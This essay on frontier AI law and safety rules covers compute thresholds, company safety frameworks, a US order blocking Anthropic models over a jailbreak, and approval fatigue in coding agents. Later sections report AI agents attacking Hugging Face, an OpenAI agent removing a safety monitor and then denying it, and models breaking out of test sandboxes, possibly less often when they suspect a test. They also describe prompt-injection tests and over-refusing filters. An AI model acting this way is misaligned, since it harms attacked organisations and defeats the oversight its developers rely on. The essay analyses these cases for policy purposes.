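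AI law has a much shorter record. The oldest legal duties on frontier developers are the European Union's. They have applied only since August 2025, and the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. They must test and secure the models, report serious incidents and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". This last duty is goal-based, because the act requires no particular test, only methods that reflect the state of the art, a standard that rises as the field improves. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

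A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter requires developers to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It is most prescriptive on security, where it lists specific controls for protecting model weights, but even there a company may use a different control that achieves the same objective.

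The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation but can't block a model. An analysis written for the Legislature called this a "very light-touch approach".

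New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and now closely resembles SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban, so its effects in practice can't be observed.

The federal government has only a voluntary scheme. In a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), President Trump told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners. The order includes a disclaimer that it does not authorise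 "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, a May draft had a 90-day window and no such disclaimer.

Congress has not enacted anything comparable. The FRONTIER Act has been before the House since July 2026 and had not become law by early December. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it first.

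| Instrument | Main form | Which models or developers | Power to stop a model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Goal-based | Models presumed risky above 10^25 operations | Yes, held by the Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU code, safety chapter | Goal-based, partly prescriptive on security | Companies that sign | None of its own | In use, voluntary |
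| California SB 53 | Disclosure | Above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | Similar to California | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US executive order | Voluntary testing | Models that pass a classified cyber threshold | None in the order | Framework finished in August 2026, unpublished |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audits and blocking | Above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | Bill before Congress |

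The most serious enforcement so far has come from California. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state issued a subpoena in September and sued in November. It accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and of obstructing the investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these claims yet.

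The caption of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 may still matter in the case, because unfair-competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes. But prosecutors evidently did not need a law about AI to bring it. Such broad duties hardly go out of date, because they apply whatever technology causes the harm. They also do little to prevent harm beforehand, since a developer could not learn from the nuisance statute how to isolate a test environment.

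### A fixed number in a moving field

Compute thresholds are the clearest case of a fixed technical number in AI law, and the two common ones date from late 2023. President Biden's order set one at 10^26 operations in October, more than any known model had then needed. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December, when perhaps one or two models exceeded it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California later adopted the 10^26 threshold.

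Lawmakers had good reasons to measure training computation. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so duties can begin before there is a model to steal or misuse. More computation has usually produced more capable models. Deliberately failing a test can hide a model's abilities but not the amount of computation used to train it.

The link between computation and capability has weakened since then. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate held after 2023, a developer could now match a December 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 4.4 × 10^23, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which would mean a 6-fold to almost 150-fold reduction over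 three years, but even a 6-fold reduction would put the same capability well below the threshold.

This has already happened near the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built from V3 with comparatively little further training and which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding benchmarks.

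The threshold also covers more models than its drafters expected. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, including some that were no longer among the best. A threshold meant to identify frontier models therefore includes older, weaker ones and misses efficient new ones.

Lawmakers foresaw some of this. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run toward its compute threshold, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The threshold therefore accounts for developers who do much of their training late, but not for a small model that learned from a large one's answers. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators first passed covered such models if they cost more than $5 million to train.

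The EU has the most flexible arrangement. A model above its threshold is only presumed dangerous, so the developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model below it because of its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act. In California, officials must review the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, though they would need to lower it if dangerous models are becoming cheaper to train.

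The June executive order ignores computation and sets its threshold by what a model can do, which in principle keeps the threshold tied to the danger. The order covers only hacking, though, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at cyberattacks would not qualify. Cyber tests also go out of date quickly, as AISI's newest range did. Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't work out for themselves whether their models are covered. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing a regularly updated screen, based on compute or capability, that tells developers whether to expect a review. That seems a better use of compute thresholds than making them the whole test, because a screening error would lead only to an unnecessary review or to a missed one that the Commission-style power to designate could still correct.

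### Why Europe postponed its high-risk duties

A different part of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, judges creditworthiness or forms part of a medical device. These duties regulate uses of AI rather than frontier models, and they are closer to ordinary product certification than anything else in AI law is. They were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses and in August 2027 for AI inside products that already need safety approval. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month.

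The Commission gave unfinished technical standards as its main reason. The act states its requirements in general terms, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", and European standards bodies were supposed to turn them into methods engineers could follow. A company that met the standards would be legally presumed to comply with the act. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the work slipped into 2026. Some countries were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the act, and the Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

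Companies could legally have complied without standards, but each would have had to devise its own proof and hope that the authorities accepted it. The shortage was therefore a real obstacle, though it also suited companies that wanted a delay for other reasons. In July 2025, the heads of dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause, citing competitiveness as well as unclear rules. Under the Commission's first proposal, the new duties would have started once the standards were ready, or on the two later dates at the latest. Lawmakers chose the fixed dates instead, which gives companies certainty but means the duties will start whether or not the standards are ready.

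These duties did not freeze practice, because they never applied and so no company kept an old method to satisfy them. This is closer to what Amalberti warned of, a safety strategy that people are not yet able to carry out. In the meantime, people such as job applicants facing a biased screening system went without the protection the duties would have given them. The EU also showed that it can amend a large technical law fairly quickly when it wants to, taking about eight months from proposal to amendment. The amendment also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which began to apply in December.

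Once the standards exist, they will be a harder test of whether AI rules freeze practice. They will be the first detailed, officially recognised methods in European AI law. Companies may choose other methods, but those that follow the standards will have an easier time with regulators, so a company with a better but unlisted method might reasonably decide not to use it. If the standards do freeze practice, the evidence should appear after 2027.

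### How companies rewrite their own limits

For most of the period since 2023, AI companies have themselves set the limits that apply to frontier AI in practice. They can revise these limits at will, so the history of the limits shows the drawbacks of flexibility.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it four times by February 2026. The first version committed the company to pausing training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The October 2024 revision allowed six months, rather than three, between certain repeat tests on an improved model. Anthropic also disclosed in that revision that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, it narrowed those rules so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders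 stealing the model's weights.

The largest change came with the third version, in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic must also publish regular risk reports and, in some cases, have outsiders review them.

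OpenAI replaced its December 2023 framework in April 2025. The new one dropped persuasion from the risks that could hold back a release and added research on newer dangers, such as models that deliberately underperform. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to announce the change and judge that overall risk would not rise much.

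Google DeepMind has revised its framework at least twice since May 2024. The company first aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute. The February 2025 version removed that fixed interval and added measures against models that deceive their developers. In September 2025 Google added harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covers, five months after OpenAI dropped the closely related category of persuasion.

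These two companies read much the same evidence and moved in opposite directions, as one would expect under the craft model. But both had signed the EU's code, which requires them to assess harmful manipulation regardless of their own frameworks. In this small example, an outside rule kept a minimum in place while a company changed its approach.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three companies have weakened or got around safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding law, and its summary leaves out how the companies tightened their frameworks. But the revisions to those frameworks do support its claim that the companies loosened their commitments.

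Evidence on whether companies keep their promises is thinner. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but says little about how would also score zero, so these figures measure disclosure at least as much as conduct.

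SB 53 was supposed to make such promises enforceable by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. An early dispute showed that this is difficult when a company can claim to know best what its own rule meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only when such a model could also act autonomously over long periods.

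The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to ten tests can break the law by skipping one, so it is legally safer to commit to "appropriate testing," which is almost impossible to violate. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework for California, so it can change the policy without affecting its legal duties. There is no proof that SB 53 caused any company to weaken a promise, but the effect is easy to predict. A legal minimum for the contents of every framework would largely prevent it.

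Companies can also use their discretion to be more cautious than their rules require. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

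This delay is the nearest thing in frontier AI to an airline refusing to fly. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed its promise to pause, but the weaker written commitment did not stop it from acting. Unlike an airline, which waits for conditions that others set and that also bind its competitors, Anthropic chose its own conditions, can end the delay whenever it likes, and has rivals who kept training. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is right, most of the delay's value lies in the security work the company does meanwhile and in the example it sets.

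### The government blocks two models

The best test of a power to block AI models without settled criteria came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates Amodei's published call for a regulator that could block dangerous models to 11 June.

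At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

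The concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had only got Fable to do routine defensive work.

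Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it had tested so that others could check, and the government has not published an assessment that contradicts it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that officials had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. He said Commerce makes such assessments at CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Other departments did not review the decision, and Kessler said the law did not require them to. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

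The legal basis was also uncertain. The letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet it restricted foreigners from everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, because the user receives answers but not the weights. Commerce had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce's best argument is probably that foreign developers could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, but those rules don't normally treat a potential transfer as a release.

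The Commerce Department allowed listed American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards", but did not say what they were. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable went back on sale the next day. Fable had been available for three days before the restrictions, which lasted 18 days.

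To get there, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and it sends blocked requests to an older model. If the company is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the filter took some useful help away from customers while adding very little safety. This resembles the defensive restrictions in French blood transfusion.

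The government's speed suited the danger. It acted within days, whereas the FAA took months to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash. If Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos's hacking abilities, acting that quickly could have prevented serious attacks.

The government had no public standard for either decision. An FAA order to ground or repair an aircraft type states the unsafe condition and what operators must do about it. In this case, Londoño (2026) complains in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, which opposes official approval of AI models, but argues that a regulator like the one for drugs would at least have had to give technical reasons and allow an appeal.

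Anthropic acknowledges that developers and governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak calls for action. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, so the company has an interest in including it. The criterion is still sensible, because blocking one model achieves little when many others give the same answer.

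The restriction changed how other companies behave. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary path. An order in early June had disclaimed licensing, but within a month companies could not safely refuse to follow it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the result as licensing in practice.

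The White House finished its testing framework in August but does not plan to publish it, and the framework does not apply to open models once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether developers may also share them with foreign governments for testing. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

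The FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation with a written procedure. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The government would have to prove its case at a fast hearing and lift the order once the risk had passed. No federal official could restrict a frontier model for catastrophic risk in any other way. On Anthropic's account of the facts, the June order would have failed the imminent-risk test, because a jailbreak that reveals what other models already reveal does not pose such a risk.

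### How much freezing there has been

No AI law now in force has clearly made a frontier developer keep an inferior safety method. This is weak evidence for detailed rules, because the laws contain hardly any. European and American lawmakers mostly chose disclosure requirements and broad goals, partly for fear that detailed rules would freeze practice, so we can't tell from their laws what a prescriptive rulebook would have done. The closest observed case is a set of requirements in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy that Amodei complained were trivial, and that the company could drop only because it had written them.

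By contrast, it is easy to see when rules have gone out of date. A model near the frontier fell below the EU's compute threshold before the duties tied to that threshold had begun. This is manageable in the EU, where officials can adjust the threshold or designate individual models, but it is more serious in California, where only the legislature can change the definition.

Flexibility has also caused problems, which are equally well documented. Within three years Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause and narrowed its protection against insiders, and OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards to match a careless rival's. Some of these changes may have been right, since the first frameworks were guesses about models that did not yet exist. But the companies made them under commercial pressure, and outsiders could object only afterwards. The June restriction shows that officials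 with wide discretion can also act arbitrarily.

The record therefore supports rules that set who decides, on what grounds and by what procedure more than rules that set technical methods. The main exception is security for model weights, because the same controls suit successive models. On public evidence, companies have scored worst on weight security, and Anthropic loosened its own standard shortly before it was due to take effect.

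## Whether adding rules to AI brings smaller gains

A sensible rule can do little good once earlier rules have dealt with the main dangers. It also takes up the time of people who must follow all the other rules. Amalberti and colleagues made this the last of their five barriers after looking at European aviation. Regulators were issuing more than 200 new policies, guidance documents and rules a year, although the accident rate had stayed at about one per million for years. The regulators never removed old rules because they knew little about which ones kept aircraft safe.

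As rules pile up, they become hard to apply and sometimes contradict one another, and pilots break more of them. Hospitals have the same problem. France revised its hospital fire rules five times in eight years, with little data on whether the rules had made fires less likely or less deadly.

The aviation claim is based on observation and doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. A flat accident rate could mean that the new rules achieved nothing, or that they offset new dangers such as busier skies. The plateau also ended, and IATA's fatal accident rate for 2021 to 2025 is roughly a fifth of the level where aviation seemed stuck. The two figures don't count quite the same events, and better aircraft may explain most of the drop. But an industry can evidently keep getting safer while adding rules.

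### When the next rule does harm

An invented example shows how the gains could shrink. Suppose ten hazards cause 512, 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 accidents a year, 1,023 in total. A regulator writes rules for them one at a time, starting with the largest. Each new rule prevents 90% of the accidents from one hazard but causes five accidents a year through extra workload and confusion.

| Rules in force | Accidents the newest rule prevents | Accidents it causes | Total accidents a year |
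|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1,023 |
| 1 | 460.8 | 5 | 567.2 |
| 3 | 115.2 | 5 | 231.6 |
| 7 | 7.2 | 5 | 143.6 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 5 | 145.0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 5 | 152.3 |

The seventh rule still helps a little, because it prevents 7.2 accidents and causes 5. The eighth does more harm than good, because it also causes 5 but prevents only 3.6. The first three rules provide 90% of the benefit.

Adding a few too many rules does little harm. With ten rules there are about nine more accidents a year than with seven, which is very few compared with the 1,023 without any rules. But a regulator that kept adding rules until it had 100, 90 of them useless, would have about 602 accidents a year, more than with the first rule alone. Removing one of the original ten at random would also be dangerous, adding 87 accidents a year on average.

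The gains shrink in this example because the list of hazards never changes. Suppose a new generation of AI models brings two more hazards, which cause 300 and 150 accidents a year. A rule against the larger one would prevent 270, nearly forty times as many as the seventh rule did. If the new models also lack the hazard behind the third rule, that rule prevents nothing and still causes five accidents. A young field may therefore need to add and remove rules faster than an old one.

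The example also assumes that the regulator knows which hazards are largest. In AI, the largest hazard may be one that nobody has seen yet, so the tenth rule could be the most valuable.

### Approvals that people stop reading

The best AI measurements of this kind concern the requirement that a person approve each action an agent takes, which quickly produces many requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to work this way by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, while the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests that they pay more attention when decisions are fewer and larger.

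To find out how closely people read a coding agent's requests, Anthropic hired a research firm to run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a model reviews each action before the agent takes it, blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

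The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour the automatic check, which it made the default for most subscribers a week after publishing these results. Still, real users would have to be more than six times as attentive as the testers to match the automatic check.

A second layer of protection may also add little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands instead of 89.0%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16, so some commands seem to have been hard for both to recognise.

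People also bypass a control that interrupts them too often. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the agent's requests for approval or told it to stop asking about typed system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. These users resemble the pilots who break more rules as the rulebook grows, and those who switch off every request also miss the few that matter.

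The benefit of a new safeguard depends on how much danger remains without it. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents had to read. An automatic reviewer cut the success rate of these attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Against Anthropic's latest models, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded without a reviewer and none succeeded with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

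### Filters that stop harmless work

An automatic check can also block safe actions. In Anthropic's check on its coding agent, a fast filter flags anything suspicious, then a slower review rechecks whatever was flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower review reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

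Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the two stages together would catch about eight of the ten dangerous ones and block 40 harmless ones. The fast filter alone would catch about nine but block roughly 850 harmless ones. Returns therefore fall steeply, because catching one more dangerous action would mean blocking about 800 more harmless ones. Programmers interrupted that often might switch the check off.

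Better engineering can improve this trade-off. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters meant to stop a model from giving people dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons. The filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. A later version, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests. At a billion requests a day, the first version would add about 3.8 million wrongful refusals and the later one at most 500,000.

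So a rule's downside can change, unlike in the invented example, where it was fixed at five accidents. Engineers can reduce the downside of an existing safeguard, which may do more good than adding another. The downside can also grow, as it did with the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June order.

### Audits that few employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few AI audit laws old enough for researchers to study. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

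The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. The law also sets no limit on bias, so an employer whose tool strongly favours one group can comply just by publishing the figures.

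Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

This is box-ticking at best, but it doesn't show that added rules bring smaller gains, because the law achieved little even as the city's first rule of its kind. A second rule might make it work much better. If every large employer had to declare whether it used an automated tool, officials would know where to look for missing audits. The ten-hazard example doesn't account for rules that achieve more together than separately.

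Laws that let frontier developers interpret their own safety frameworks could likewise produce more and more documents without showing whether the models are safer.

### Rules and judgement for the models themselves

AI companies also write rules for their models, and they disagree about how detailed these should be. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, used to include a lot of style advice. In October 2026, the company removed most of it and reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

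Some old advice has become unnecessary. OpenAI once told its models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that newer models learn to do this in training. The rule had made up for a weakness that no longer existed.

The document also grew in places. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found several new pages on how to use context, such as a user's earlier conversations. He considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and still built on rules of action. OpenAI gives a good reason to keep explicit rules. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, people outside the company would have nothing specific to object to, and the model would decide the hard cases.

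OpenAI's evidence for its approach is that newer models follow the Spec better in its own tests. A model grades the answers using a short note on what counts as compliance, and a researcher checks each test question. The comparison slightly favours newer models because it also judges older ones by later policies. The results are reasonable evidence that OpenAI has become better at training models to follow a written description, but they don't show whether values or detailed rules make the better description. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

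Anthropic leans further towards judgement in its equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The document accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and Anthropic worries that following a rule where it makes no sense could also teach a model something unintended. If a model always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

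*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers some evidence for this kind of spillover. Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This effect disappeared when the users in the training examples explained that they wanted the flawed code for a security class. The result supports Anthropic's view that narrow training can have broad effects and that the reason given for an action matters. But the researchers trained the model on bad conduct, so the experiment is weaker evidence that a strict, well-meant rule would do similar damage.

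*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), by Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, is a closer test. It compared models trained on a list of specific principles with models trained on one general principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models learned to avoid many kinds of harmful behaviour from the general principle, but the detailed list still gave better control over particular harms. Today's models are far more capable and may need less detail.

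Microsoft puts more weight on obedience. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft built around human control and meant to guide the company's models from 2027. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge it by.

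The three companies agree more than these descriptions suggest. Anthropic also has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as help create biological weapons, and OpenAI sets some limits that no customer can override. The companies differ mainly over everyday conduct, where mistakes are frequent but can usually be corrected. This is where companies can most easily do without detailed rules, because they can drop one, watch what happens and put it back.

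### A twelvefold drop between models

Some recent gains in AI safety have been much too large for an industry that has reached a plateau. Anthropic tests whether its models will leave a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

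A new written rule is unlikely to explain the improvement. Anthropic published Claude's constitution months before it released Mythos 5, and the constitution already included an instruction not to undermine human oversight. The company more likely changed how it trained the later model, perhaps because Mythos 5 had attacked real organisations during the British test in July. Rules may still have helped indirectly, since a company that has to publish its results has more reason to improve them.

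Part of the drop could also come from models recognising the test. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never left the sandbox when it suspected a test, and otherwise left as often as Mythos 5 did. If it suspected a test 43% of the time, as Anthropic's figure suggests, it would have left in about 22% of runs, far above the 3.1% measured. If it suspected one 96% of the time, as in the British institute's alignment test, it would have left in under 2%, and awareness could explain the whole improvement.

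The result for Claude Opus 5.5 makes that less likely. It left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, which voices suspicion of being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models. If suspicion were the main cause, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse. The near-identical scores may also mean that gains on this hazard are levelling off, while other hazards remain large.

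### How to remove rules

The simplest way to stop rules piling up is to give each one an expiry date. Most Australian federal regulations lapse after ten years unless the government remakes them. Ten years is far too long for an AI test procedure, but it could suit a ban on models that help novices make pathogens. Expiry dates only help if officials examine each rule before renewing it, rather than renewing rules in bulk.

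Reviewers also have to be careful not to drop rules that work. In the ten-hazard example, the first rule cuts one hazard's accidents from 512 a year to 51. A reviewer who saw only the 51 might think the hazard minor and drop the most valuable rule. Recording how serious the hazard was before the rule took effect would help prevent this.

A government can also set itself a target for cutting rules. British Columbia counted its regulatory requirements in 2001 and cut them by more than a third within three years. This shows that large cuts are possible, but a requirement for a fire exit counts the same as one for a duplicate form, so the total doesn't show which requirements protected people.

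The same rule can apparently do a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how people take it up. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals adopted a checklist. But Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) found no significant change across 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the province had pressed hospitals to adopt checklists. Both studies compared results before and after adoption, so other changes could have affected them. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design in Norway, introducing the checklist to surgical units in random order, and found that the complication rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

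Staff at Boston Medical Center also tested removal by switching off or changing heart-monitor alarms that rarely required action (Whalen et al., 2014). Audible alarms on the ward fell by 89%, and the staff reported no resulting harm to patients. One ward is too small a sample to rule out rare harm, but nurses who hear fewer false alarms should find it easier to respond to real ones.

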